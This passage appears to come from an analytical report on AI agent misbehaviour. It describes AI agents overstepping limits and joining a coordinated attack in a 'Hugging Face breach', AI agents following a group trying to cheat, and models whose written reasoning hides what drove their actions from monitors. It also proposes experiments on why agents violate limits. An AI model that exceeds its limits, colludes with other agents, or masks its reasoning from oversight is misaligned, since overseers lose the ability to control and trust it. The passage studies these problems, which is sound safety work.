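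The same problem affects the Hugging Face figures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR mostly studied those that had used the main message board. The finding that over 90% joined the attack therefore describes agents already in contact with a group that was trying to cheat. Many of the other agents may never have had the opportunity to join.

A model's written reasoning may also fail to show what caused its action. A model might write that something is out of scope because people often write this in reports on security tests, even if its next action depends on something else. It might also leave out a consideration that affected its decision. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better behaved in OpenAI's alignment tests but harder to monitor through its written reasoning, so such reasoning may become less useful as evidence.

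Controlled experiments could better distinguish misclassification from a drive to finish the task as causes of violations. Researchers could test the same agent while varying whether a limit is stated explicitly and whether the task can be completed within it. If violations came mostly from misclassification, stating the limit clearly should prevent most of them. If they continued, especially when the task was impossible, the drive to finish would be a more likely cause. AISI has observed violations under explicit limits and violations on solvable tasks, but in different models and tests. METR couldn't run new experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
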